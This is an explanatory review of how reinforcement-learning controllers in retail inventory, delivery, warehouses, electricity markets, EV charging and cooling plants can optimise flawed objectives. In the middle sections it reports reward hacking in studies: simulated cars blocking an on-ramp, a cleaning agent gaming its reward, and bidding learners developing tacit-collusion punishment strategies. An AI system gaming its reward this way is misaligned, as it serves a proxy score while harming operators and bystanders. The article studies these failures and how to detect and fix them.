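Maintaining a reinforcement learning system takes specialists. Alibaba's earlier system grouped similar products and trained a separate model for each group, which took a dedicated team of algorithm scientists. The conventional method, which forecasts demand and then computes an order, needed only engineers and one or two scientists. The new system uses one model for all products, with much less duplication, but Alibaba still aims to retrain it every six weeks or so on the latest 90 days of data. At the same rate of savings, a retailer with a hundredth of Alibaba's stock would save about 133,000 yuan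 a year, which would probably not pay for one scientist.

### A low stockout rate that hides lost sales

This example uses invented numbers, not Alibaba results. Over 100 days, a shop starts each morning with 11 units of a product. Demand is 10 units a day on 95 days and 500 a day on five promotion days. The shop runs out only on the promotion days, so its stockout rate is 5%. Total demand is 950 + 2,500 = 3,450 units, and the shop sells 950 + 55 = 1,005. It therefore loses sales of 2,445 units, about 71% of demand.

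A second shop starts each of the five promotion days with 501 units but stocks only 9 on ten of the ordinary days. Its stockout rate is 10%, twice the first shop's, yet it loses sales of only 10 units in total, or 0.3% of demand. Turnover time is under a tenth of a day in both shops, too little to affect the comparison. An objective with Alibaba's weighting would rank the first shop well ahead.

The fill rate, the share of demand that the shop meets, would show the difference. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), an open test suite for inventory methods, reports it separately from the service level, unfulfilled demand and average inventory. With real data, though, calculating the fill rate requires inferring demand. An analyst who mistakes recorded sales for demand will conclude that the first shop met 100% of demand.

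Alibaba's policy receives upcoming promotions as an input. But the stockout rate in its objective penalizes a sold-out promotion day the same as a sold-out ordinary day, so the policy gets no extra reward for keeping products in stock during a promotion.

### Four faults and how to spot them

A bad result can also come from a sound objective. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) trained ordering policies at Amazon with a reward that penalized every lost sale. They tested the policies on grocery sales from Ecuador, where an earthquake had caused a spike in demand. After the spike, one policy ordered more and more as its stock grew, because its training had not included such high stock levels. Across 200 policies, each trained on 1,000 products, the median reward was about 2,200, but a few policies did so badly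 that the mean was about −735,000. Adding a training penalty that pushed policies to order less as stock rose kept the mean near 2,200.

That failure showed up in the reward. A poor reward is probably caused by the training or its data. If the reward is high but the people running the operation are unhappy, the first thing to check is the objective, which can be wrong in four ways.

The simplest fault is an omitted cost, such as wear in the battery example. In *gym-invmgmt*, the fixed cost of placing an order is zero unless the user enters one. A policy trained with that default isn't penalized for placing many small orders, so it may send a truck for three boxes. An omitted cost shows up in operation when something outside the score gets worse soon after the switch, such as the number of weekly deliveries, overtime or supplier complaints, so operators need to record these quantities before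 the new system starts. They can then subtract the missing cost from the reward or set a limit on it. Some costs, such as harm to delivery workers, may never appear in the company's accounts.

An objective can include every cost and still have the wrong weights. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, explains that a learner maximises the reward as written, so the ratio of the energy weight to the comfort weight fixes the trade-off. A rough calculation in money can test a weight. Suppose a product sells 100 units a day, costs 50 yuan and earns a margin of 10 yuan. Two days of stock tie up 10,000 yuan, which costs 380 yuan a year at the 3.8% implied by Alibaba's savings estimate. One percentage point of stockouts means 3.65 days a year, and if each loses half a day's sales, the lost margin is about 1,825 yuan. On these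 figures, an objective that weights two days of stock and one point of stockouts equally undervalues availability nearly fivefold. Storage costs, unsold goods and customers who come back later would narrow the gap.

Counting the same benefit twice also distorts the weights in an objective. A building controller in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) has weights of 0.2 for comfort, 0.4 for energy cost and 0.4 for carbon emissions. Using less energy usually reduces both cost and emissions, so saving energy has up to four times the weight of comfort.

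When the weights are wrong, staff tend to keep correcting the system in the same direction, for instance by topping up its orders for bestsellers. The remedy is to train policies with several weightings and let managers choose from the results. This is easier if the company stores the raw metrics. Rawat reports that Facebook's Horizon platform stores them and combines them into a reward only at training time, so engineers can change the weights without collecting new data. Alibaba sets the weights from the business targets for its products, since availability matters most for bestsellers and turnover matters most for slow sellers. If nobody wants to trade a requirement away, designers can take it out of the reward and make it a fixed limit.

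The measurement in the stockout example is faulty because it counts days, while the shop cares about units. The comfort formula in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* has a similar gap, because it counts no discomfort when a building is unoccupied, whatever the temperature. The trained controller had zero comfort violations, but that result leaves out anyone working late in a zone that the schedule lists as empty. *PIRS* (2026) shows how to isolate this kind of fault by holding the reward weights fixed and changing only the definition of comfort, so that any difference in the results comes from the measurement.

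A measurement fault is likely when the score improves but an independent check does not. A shop can compare its stockout rate with customers' searches for unavailable products, and a building manager can compare the comfort score with complaints. To check its estimates of the demand hidden by stockouts, a retailer could overstock a random sample of products during a promotion. Sales of those products would then show the full demand, which the retailer could compare with what its extrapolation would have predicted.

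The last fault is a horizon that is too short. Facebook used to decide which notifications to send with a system that, according to Rawat, could not capture value arriving long after the decision. Activity rose after it replaced that system with a reinforcement learning policy for some notifications. In a warehouse, the delayed result is often a loss, as when a policy looks good for 90 days but leaves stock that the company then has to sell at a discount. Operators can check for this by scoring the same policies over 90 and 180 days. If the ranking changes, 90 days is too short, and the designers need to extend the period or put a value on whatever is left at the end.

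### Why harder optimisation can widen the gap

Suppose a planner compares n plans. Plan i has a true value v(i) and a score

s(i) = v(i) + e(i)

where e(i) is an error that averages zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest score. Call the truly best plan k. The highest score can't be lower than s(k), so on average it is at least v(k). And v(k) is at least as high as the true value of whichever plan the planner picked. On average, then, the winning score is at least as high as the winner's true value, and usually higher, even though every score was fair before the choice. The post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the name of this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

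The more plans a search compares, the more it tends to overestimate the best-scoring one. If all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations for three plans, 2.5 for a hundred and about 4.4 for 100,000. If the standard deviation is 2% of costs, the best-scoring of 100,000 equally good plans would appear to save nearly 9% but would actually save nothing.

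Real plans are rarely independent. Two schedules that differ by one delivery depend on the same demand forecast and share most of its error. This shared error shifts every score together, so it doesn't affect which plan wins. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the figure of 4.4 falls to 1.4. A forecast that is 10% too high still inflates every plan's score, but this shared error does not grow as the planner examines more plans. The excess also shrinks as the plans' true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they recalculated the expected disappointment in a correction to their paper.

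Scoring the winner again on fresh data removes the bias from its estimate. Alibaba does something similar by choosing policies on one set of products and reporting results on another set from later months. A planner can also pull each estimate towards the average, noisy ones further, so a well-measured plan can beat a poorly measured one that initially scored slightly higher. Controllers for cooling plants have used uncertainty margins for a similar purpose.

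Random errors of this sort lead to disappointment, but they rarely make the chosen plan worse than a random one. A plan does real harm only when it raises the score by damaging something the score leaves out. Suppose cutting stock by x days adds x to the score but causes unscored lost sales that cost x²/10, so the true value is x − x²/10. A cut of 5 days is worth 2.5, a cut of 10 is worth nothing, and a cut of 15 loses 7.5. A weak optimiser that stops at 5 does well by accident, but a stronger one with the same objective goes on to 15.

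### Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards

Researchers have tested this in simulators where they define both the faulty reward and the true one, so they can measure the gap. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study, used four such environments and varied the size of the model, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher faulty reward and a lower true one. Sometimes the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. Tests of a weaker version of a controller may therefore give an operator little warning about a stronger one.

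Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used several of the same simulations. In one, a few automated cars drive among human drivers on a highway. The goal is to reduce everyone's total commute time, but the cars' reward is based on average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. After training, the automated cars blocked an on-ramp, which let the highway traffic move fast while the cars behind them on the ramp stood still.

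The table shows the true reward in three simulations, where values closer to zero are better. The base policy represents a controller already in use.

| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the faulty reward | Same, but kept close to the base policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
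| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the limited range of situations in which the correlation was observed. Average speed tracks commute time in the situations that the base policy produces, and human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Training the system to maximize average speed drives it into situations like that one, where nobody had checked whether the correlation holds.

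Their remedy penalizes the system for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. This recovered most of the possible gain in traffic and insulin dosing, but did little in the pandemic simulation, whose faulty reward omits the political damage from restrictions and whose base policy was far from the best possible.

Penalizing only unusual actions was less reliable. In insulin dosing, it left the true reward at −74.8 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy, because each slightly reduced dose looks like a small change, but the reductions eventually move blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a stock policy that trimmed every order by 2% could slowly empty the warehouse even though each order looked normal.

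Newer methods are designed to depend less on a single faulty reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy for the worst case among rewards that have a chosen correlation with the faulty one. The resulting policies had better worst-case results than those from the earlier method, but the designer has to choose the correlation, and there is no settled way to do so. A second version assumes that the designer can list the terms the true reward might contain, but doesn't know their weights. It lost much of its advantage when the true reward included terms missing from the list, so it is better suited to wrong weights than to omitted terms.

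Another approach is to correct the reward after seeing the behavior it produces. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a learner that found two ways to collect reward in a simple simulated cleaning task without doing the job properly. The designers had to discover these tricks before they could add a penalty aimed at them. The penalty removed both tricks from the final policy and restored much of the true performance.

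*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates more of the work of correcting a reward. Its method runs the trained policy and a reference policy, collects judgments of which result is better, and uses them to learn a correction to the reward. It then retrains the policy and repeats the comparison. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference in all four test environments, though the judgments came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward. Longer training on the repaired reward gave equal or better results in traffic and the pandemic simulation, but in insulin dosing performance eventually got worse again.

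A retailer could try the same procedure with its managers. It would show them a month of orders from the old policy and a month from the new one, along with the resulting stock, deliveries and complaints, and ask which month they preferred. The managers would answer more slowly and less consistently than the simulated judge, but they could consider problems that nobody had thought to include in the reward.

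## Costs that fall outside the objective: workers, markets and other controllers

Managers can correct a reward only for harms they know about. A delivery rider's near miss, a higher electricity bill in another company's territory or an overloaded transformer down the street may never appear in the operator's figures. Economists call such costs externalities, and in the terms used for faulty objectives they are omitted costs. They fall on people outside the company or low in its hierarchy. Few of the systems described below are known to use reinforcement learning, and several of the harms would also occur with a fixed rule.

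### Delivery deadlines and rider safety

When a customer in China orders a meal, the delivery platform's software assigns the order to a rider and sets a time limit, which counts down on the rider's phone. For years Meituan and Ele.me, two of the largest platforms, fined riders who were late. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) reports that the pressure can lead riders to speed or run red lights, endangering themselves and pedestrians. If running a light helps a rider beat the countdown, the platform's punctuality figure improves. Riders told Seow and Zhang (2021) that the time limit also covered food preparation, so they had to make up for slow kitchens on the road.

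Xinhua does not describe how the software calculates the deadlines. A fixed table of travel times would put riders under the same pressure, but learning from past trips could make it worse. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes for a rider who obeys traffic lights and 26 for one who doesn't. If half the riders run red lights, the recorded average is 28 minutes, and a deadline set there makes every law-abiding rider late. More riders then run red lights, and the next average is lower. This mechanism is possible, but nobody has documented it at either company.

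The evidence of harm consists mainly of riders' accounts and the platforms' decisions to change their rules. A comparison of accident rates under tight and loose deadlines would be much stronger evidence, because without one it is hard to separate the effect of the deadline from other reasons to hurry. Riders paid by the order earn more by working faster, even when nobody fines them. In Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), one rider in Tianjin said that when a residential compound barred scooters, walking in and out took at least 20 minutes and delayed all the orders after it.

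Meituan promised in December 2024 to replace late fines with a points system by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026), published on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that the company says it completed the change nationwide in 2025. Meituan also forces riders to log off after 12 hours of carrying orders. Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* reports that Ele.me agreed with its riders in 2025 to phase out late penalties. Ele.me deducted service points for lateness during its trials, and China Daily found riders' reactions mixed. One rider told the paper that the system used to give out up to 12 orders at once and now stops at six or seven.

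The platforms have tried two ways of allowing for red lights. Meituan's earlier method adds time based on the average wait at each junction, so a rider who runs the light still gets the allowance and gains time. In parts of Suzhou, the app has since July 2026 recorded the actual wait and added it back, and three platforms have promised trials in Beijing. Running the light then gives a rider no advantage against the deadline, although waiting still means fewer deliveries an hour. Meituan also paid 70 million yuan in 2025 to reward waiting at lights, in almost 1.28 million payments of about 55 yuan each. It reports that a pilot cut waiting time at restaurants by 18% per order. Accident rates would be a better test of road safety than these figures, which measure effort and time.

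In December 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, found that Deliveroo's shift-booking system discriminated against riders. The system lowered the ranking of anyone who missed a booked shift without cancelling early enough, whatever the reason, so riders who were ill or on strike lost access to the best shifts. Deliveroo had already stopped using it. The ruling did not depend on machine learning, since a simple score that ignored the reason for an absence was enough for the court to find discrimination.

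### Injuries in automated warehouses

Amazon's shelf-carrying robots save workers miles of walking but remove the pauses between items. Managers set the quota, which determines whether a faster robot gives a worker more rest or more items to lift. The published injury figures mostly predate DeepFleet, and none isolates the effect of a learned controller.

The sources disagree about whether robots make warehouse work safer. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) covers an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, and OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition. Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety* (2023) includes Amazon's own comparison. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses and found that robots reduced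 serious injuries but increased minor ones, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) also reports their results.

| Who compared the sites | Period | Robotic sites against others |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal (Marketplace) | 2016–2019 | Serious injury rate more than 50% higher |
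| Union coalition (OnLabor) | 2019 | 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54% higher |
| Amazon (Retail Brew) | 2022 | Recordable injuries 15% lower, lost-time injuries 18% lower |
| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (George Mason University) | Published 2025 | Severe injuries 40% lower, non-severe 77% higher |

The groups do not all count the same injuries or the same years, so their figures can differ without any being false. The academic result also depends heavily on the choice of measure. A manager who tracks only severe injuries would see a 40% fall. But total injuries rise whenever non-severe injuries make up more than about a third of those at a traditional site, because the 77% increase in non-severe injuries then outweighs the 40% decrease in severe ones.

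If the robots themselves are not causing the injuries, the most plausible cause is work pace. Carrier Management (2020), drawing on Reveal's investigation, reports that workers had to handle about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and as many as 400 at robotic ones. Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, told Reveal that workers who have to keep up with faster robots will suffer more injuries. OSHA had warned Amazon in 2015 about ergonomic risks at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey. Burtch and colleagues found that the rise in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around Prime Day and the winter holidays, which also fits this explanation. If pace is the cause, a lower quota would prevent many injuries without changing the robots.

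### How a profit-maximising bidder can raise prices

Electricity markets in many countries use an auction in which the most expensive accepted offer sets the price for everyone. Suppose a company owns two 50 MW plants that cost 20 euros per MWh to run. When both run, the price is 40 euros and the company earns 100 × (40 − 20) = 2,000 euros an hour. If it holds one back, a rival's more expensive plant has to run, the price rises to 70 euros, and the company earns 50 × (70 − 20) = 2,500. A learner rewarded with profit could discover this strategy by trial and error, either by switching the second plant off or by pricing it too high to be accepted.

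The company in this example needs no help from its rivals, whereas in tacit collusion competitors jointly keep prices high without any agreement, usually because each expects the others to respond to a price cut with their own. Suppose a firm earns 100 a day while everyone bids high. If it undercuts its rivals, it earns 150 on the first day, but they then bid low for five days and it earns 40 on each. It makes 350 over the six days, compared with 600 if it had kept bidding high. A learner with a discount factor of 0 would undercut, but one with a discount factor near 1 and a memory of past rounds could learn to keep bidding high.

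Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for this behaviour in a simulation. Four generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW sold power across a seven-node network. Customers bought 66, 85 or 96 MW, depending on the scenario, whatever the price. Each generator's learner chose one number, which set how steeply its asking price rose above its true cost as it sold more. The researchers trained the learners under 18 combinations of demand, cost differences and network limits, for 100,000 market rounds each, with a discount factor of 0.99. Within each combination, demand and costs stayed constant, so any movement in prices came from the bidding.

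Markups over the competitive price were generally modest when power could flow freely and much higher when the lines had limits. A generator behind a congested line can charge more without any coordination, so a high price alone does not establish collusion. The researchers chose three of the 18 cases for closer study and tested each in three ways:

- They made one generator pursue immediate profit and watched whether the others punished it by cutting their bids, then raised them again.
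- They retrained the learners with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit.
- They let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable immediate bid, to see whether an early gain led to lower profits later.

In both low-demand cases, all three tests gave results consistent with tacit collusion. In the third case, which had medium demand, none of them did, which suggests ordinary market power. Even in the low-demand cases, the short-sighted learners did not consistently bid lower, though they stopped punishing a rival that undercut them. Part of the markup therefore came from the network.

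This is good evidence that learners can develop punishment strategies nobody programmed, but weak evidence of how often they would. The researchers picked the most suspicious cases, partly on the basis that a generator could gain by deviating, which is half of what the last test checks. During training, the component that scored each learner's bids could also use joint market information, whereas real competitors would train on what they can see themselves. Real demand and costs also change constantly, which makes a rival's punishment harder to recognise.

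### What investigators have found in real electricity markets

Australia's National Electricity Market clears every five minutes, and generators may revise the quantities they offer almost until the last moment. The AEMC, the commission that writes the market's rules, warned in a staff paper that these features make it prone to algorithmic collusion. Electricity is also a uniform product, demand barely responds to price, and competitors can watch one another closely. The paper's evidence of actual harm came from other industries. In German petrol retailing, average margins rose by 9% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% in local markets with only two stations.

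The staff paper also counts the pricing of a textbook on Amazon as algorithmic collusion. One seller set its price at 1.27 times its competitors' average, and another at 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. With only two sellers, each full round of repricing raised the price by about 27%, and it reached $23 million in 2011. Neither seller could have profited from that price, so the case is better described as a faulty interaction between two fixed pricing rules.

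The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* counts 73 million revised bids in 2025, up from 5.4 million in 2020, mostly from batteries with automated bidding. It found no sustained market power across the market and judged most conduct consistent with supply conditions, although some bidding by companies that own several plants might be an exercise of market power. It lists collusion through bidding software as a risk. In New South Wales, when supply was tightest, two batteries whose owners had no other generation offered 60% of their capacity below the market price, while five batteries belonging to larger portfolios offered 35%. This gap can be explained without algorithms, because owners with other plants have a reason to hold a battery back to protect those plants' earnings. The sample is also small, at seven batteries.

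Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, found more direct evidence that software matters. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the Australian battery capacity whose software provider is known. Batteries with the same software tend to bid alike, but a shared forecast could explain that. To look for other causes, Eschenbaum estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth later in the day, lowered the bid for some of its overpriced capacity to the market price, and recalculated the auction. If a battery's owner would have gained 100 dollars from the lower bid, the owner's profit alone cannot explain the higher one. But if the lower bid would also have cost other owners with the same software 120 dollars, a system that gave their losses a weight of at least 100/120, or 0.83, would have kept the higher bid.

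The estimated weight was close to 1 in the evening peak, but only where one provider's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Eschenbaum replaced the batteries sharing the software with 500 matched groups that did not share it, and none explained the bids as well. The estimated cost to consumers was 5.5 million dollars a year, and it would grow with the battery fleet. The method infers what the software appears to maximise without inspecting the code, and it depends on the estimate of what stored energy is worth. It therefore supports a finding of joint restraint but does not show whether anyone designed that restraint.

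Before that study appeared, Fluence (2026) had told the regulator that algorithmic collusion was not occurring in the Australian market and was unlikely to occur. The company said that Mosaic forecasts prices with machine learning and then optimises bids within fixed constraints, rather than using reinforcement learning, and that human traders set the strategy and can override it. This answers the concern about learning algorithms that discover punishment strategies, but it does not rebut Eschenbaum's finding, because an ordinary optimiser can also withhold supply if its forecasts or settings lead it to. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* separately defends bidding software on the grounds that it helps new battery owners compete with the large generators. The regulator's figures support that view, since ownership became less concentrated in 2025 and evening prices fell.

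European authorities are still adapting their surveillance. ACER (2026), the EU agency for energy regulators, was reviewing 453 suspected breaches of its market-abuse rules in mid-2026, but it does not say how many involved algorithms.

### Ten thousand chargers and one cheap hour

Controllers can also raise costs by acting in the same way at the same time, even without market power. Suppose 10,000 electric cars each need 14 kWh overnight, and each has a 7 kW charger set to start when the cheap rate begins at midnight. This schedule is best for each owner, but together the chargers raise demand by 70 MW (10,000 × 7 kW) at midnight and keep it there for two hours. Spreading the same 140 MWh evenly over eight hours would add only 17.5 MW.

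A simple timer is enough to cause this. Reinforcement learning would have the same result if each charger trained alone against fixed prices, because the charger's experience would not link its own start time to the peak.

Trials with real drivers confirm the problem. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues with 202 car owners in Alberta, Canada, in 2023. The researchers grouped the recorded charging into sets of ten cars and compared each set's demand with the limit of an imaginary transformer. A reward for off-peak charging raised off-peak overloads by 133%, and total overloads more than doubled. Managed charging, in which a coordinator spreads out the demand, halved them. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) reports an earlier pilot that used charging sessions from real cars to calculate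 what would have happened if every car had waited for a cheap rate at midnight. On several days, the new peak was well above the peak from unmanaged charging.

Staggered starts slow the jump in load, but they lower the peak only if the delays are long enough. British rules require new home chargers to add a random delay, by default up to ten minutes. With the 10,000 cars, this would spread the jump over ten minutes and give power stations time to respond, but all the cars would be charging by 12:10 and the load would still reach 70 MW. With random starts over six hours, about a third of the cars would be charging at any one time after the first two hours, for a load of about 23 MW.

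That average does not show overloads on individual streets. If ten of the cars share a transformer that can supply 24 kW, it can charge three of them at once. If the cars started charging at random times over six hours, four or more would be charging together about 44% of the time between two and six in the morning. Preventing this requires a local limit or a coordinator that has a record of which cars share the transformer.

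In Utrecht, an operator of public charging stations tried something close to that. Brinkel and colleagues, whose trial also appears in *The overlooked price feedback*, combined hourly electricity prices with a network charge that depended on how heavily each transformer was loaded. They capped the cheapest tiers to keep demand from becoming concentrated later. Time spent in congestion fell by 21%, from 1.6% to 1.3% of the total. A tariff can also discourage peaks directly. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) cites a Swedish simulation by Lundblad and colleagues in which every car was electric. Average peak load on local grids rose by 73% when cars followed hourly prices, 51% with drivers' recorded habits, and 10% when households also paid for their highest monthly demand.

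Simulations of this kind can exaggerate the peak if they treat prices as fixed. When enough cars or home batteries move to the cheapest hour, the wholesale price in that hour rises, and some of them can charge for less at another time. According to both of these 2026 papers, this feedback limits the peaks on local grids. It doesn't help under a fixed night rate, which does not rise however many cars respond. 70 MW is also small in a large national market, so it could overload local equipment before it raised the wholesale price much.

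### Finding these costs before release

An operator can start by listing everyone who has to act on the system's output, supplies something it depends on, or shares equipment with it. For a delivery deadline, that list includes riders, restaurants, pedestrians and the guards at residential gates. Talking to them takes little effort, and riders could have explained years ago that the deadline included cooking time. But a list doesn't show how badly each group is affected, and it tends to leave out people with no visible connection to the company. A charger manufacturer would probably list its customers and the network operator, but might overlook the neighbours whose cars run another firm's software.

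The next step is to measure outcomes that the reward leaves out, but the result can depend on the denominator. Suppose a robotic site has 54% more serious injuries per worker than a conventional one, and each worker handles four times as many items. Serious injuries per item are about 60% lower, so a manager who tracks only that figure would report a safer warehouse. Recording injuries per hour worked, by severity, would avoid this mistake. Measurement still misses injuries that workers don't report and strain that takes years to appear, and a battery owner has no data on what its bids cost other companies' customers.

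Problems caused by many controllers acting at once call for a simulation with many copies of the controller. A charger company could run one copy, then a hundred, then ten thousand, and check the load on the region and on each transformer. A small live trial would miss the peak because too few chargers take part, and its two groups may affect each other through the shared network. A developer of bidding software could vary the software's market share from 10% to 50% and repeat the forced-deviation test from the generator study. The results depend on how the simulator treats prices and how the copies differ, since real chargers have different owners, settings and arrival times.

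Even a good test of many copies of a product leaves out the software other companies will be running. It also requires knowing how widely the product is used, which a battery owner usually cannot find out. Eschenbaum had to work out by hand which software each Australian battery used. When the regulator asked in 2026 whether bids submitted by software should carry a label, Fluence opposed the idea, arguing that many traders would put the label on all their bids.

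## Setting limits and a fallback: the cooling-plant trials

Designers who make a requirement a fixed limit also need a fallback that returns control to the existing system when the new controller can't stay within that limit. The most detailed public account of this work is about BCOOLER, a cooling-plant controller that Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies tested at two live sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

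### What the controller sets

A chiller plant makes cold water and pumps it through a building, where the water absorbs heat from the air. Chillers move that heat into a second loop of water, called condenser water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Running the towers harder uses more power but makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers use less. Trane's existing controller used written rules to select which machines ran and at what setpoints.

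BCOOLER made those choices through an action with 12 parts. These are the parts at one of the sites:

| Setting | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature for each of three chillers (three parts) | 40–52°F |
| Chillers running with compressors | 0–3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower temperature | 40–100°F |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| Condenser-water pumps running | 1–3 |
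| Pressure difference in the chilled water | 12.5–20 psi |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Chillers in free cooling, which needs cold weather and no compressors | 0–3 |
| Free-cooling water temperature | 42–52°F |

BCOOLER's reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step, and left out the rest of the building. If warmer water made the building's fans run harder, the reward would not count the extra electricity, so the limits on water temperature had to partly compensate for the omission.

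An action constraint is a limit on a command, such as "set this chiller no higher than 42°F", and software can check it before sending the command. An observation constraint is a limit on a future measurement, such as "the water leaving the plant stays at or below 45°F" (about 7°C), so the controller can only predict whether a command will satisfy it. BCOOLER had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. One of the temperature limits depended on six other quantities, some of which were live measurements and others values that the facility manager could change.

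The facility managers had never written such a list before. They could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they found it much harder to describe every unacceptable situation in advance.

### From 100,000 candidates to one command

BCOOLER has no network that outputs an action directly. It searches for one at every step:

1. It generates about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy the action constraints, most of them close to the current settings.
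2. Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes for each candidate, and the highest or lowest value that each limited measurement would reach. The networks share a design but start from different random weights and see the training data in a different order.
3. It removes every candidate that might break an observation constraint, after allowing a margin for uncertainty.
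4. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted power, again with a margin. In 5% of steps it tries a promising but uncertain candidate instead.

The search must finish within a minute, while the readings are still current. Experiments take up 5% of the 288 daily steps, or about 14 a day, and all of them must meet the same limits.

In step 3, a candidate stays in if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

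where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the controller is. BCOOLER used α = 1. Here is the rule with invented numbers and a limit of 45°F:

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | With margin | Predicted power (kW) | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 45.2 | 385 ± 8 | 393 |
| B | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 400 ± 10 | 410 |
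| C | 43.5 ± 0.3 | 43.8 | 404 ± 3 | 407 |

Candidate A would use the least power, and its average predicted temperature is below the limit, but the rule removes it because the networks' temperature predictions vary too much. The controller then chooses C over B because the predictions of C's power use vary less. With α = 0.5, A's adjusted temperature would have been 44.9, and the controller would have sent A.

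The margin measures how much the networks disagree, not how wrong they are. All ten learn from the same records, so a faulty sensor can give them all the same error. A search through 100,000 candidates also tends to favour those whose temperature or power the networks underestimate, which is the selection error described earlier. Even if σ accurately measured a normally distributed error, a candidate that only just satisfied the rule would break the limit about one time in six. Luo and colleagues claim only that the limits hold if the prediction model is correct. An operator can test the margin by counting how often the real measurement exceeds the prediction plus the margin, and raise α if that happens too often.

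### A model that ignored the settings

Many of the first models' predictions stayed the same whatever the settings were, which made them useless for choosing between settings. The historical records covered less than a year, and many settings hardly varied in them because the old controller followed fixed rules. A network could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, so the usual accuracy measure did not reveal the fault. The uncertainty margin does not reveal it either if all ten networks ignore a setting in the same way.

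The team found it by adapting unit tests, which software engineers use to check that one small piece of a program behaves as expected. For each test, the team took a recorded moment, changed one setting, and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change that engineers expected. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a load of around 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat), but less at 800 tons. A model that predicts no change when a second chiller starts fails both tests.

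The team collected a few dozen relationships like this from cooling engineers and the plant's records, and generated many tests from them. It averaged the gaps between predicted and expected changes into a single score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to release a new model.

To make the networks respond to the settings, the team gave each prediction only the settings that directly affect it and a handful of measurements, keeping 50 of the 176 available measurements overall. The team accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so the team trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which had varied the settings much more. This meant leaving out about ten times as much data from the old controller.

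Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) met the same problem in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They trained a model to predict when a simulated vehicle would come too close to a wall. Training on runs that each repeated a single action gave a lower prediction error than training on runs with constantly changing actions, but the resulting model was worse at preventing collisions.

Unit tests cover only relationships that engineers already know, and their expected values can be wrong when they come from old records. If the old controller ran two chillers only on humid days, for example, the records mix the effect of the second chiller with that of humidity. The BCOOLER team reduced this problem by comparing records from similar conditions.

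### Limits that did not fit the plant

At some steps BCOOLER found no acceptable action. Suppose two running chillers need at least 3,000 gallons a minute, one pump can deliver 2,500, and another limit forbids starting a second pump for the next half hour. Each limit is reasonable, but together they rule out every action. When this happened, the old controller took over, and the team worked with Trane to find the conflicting limits and fix them.

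Limits that were too strict were harder to notice, because BCOOLER kept running and just saved less energy. The team found some by comparing its decisions with those of the old controller, which sometimes took actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take. It found others because both controllers were breaking them. Operators can catch many such errors before launch by checking each proposed limit against a year of the existing controller's records. If that controller often breaks a limit, an engineer has to decide whether the limit is wrong or the plant has been running badly, because relaxing the limit automatically could make an old fault permanent.

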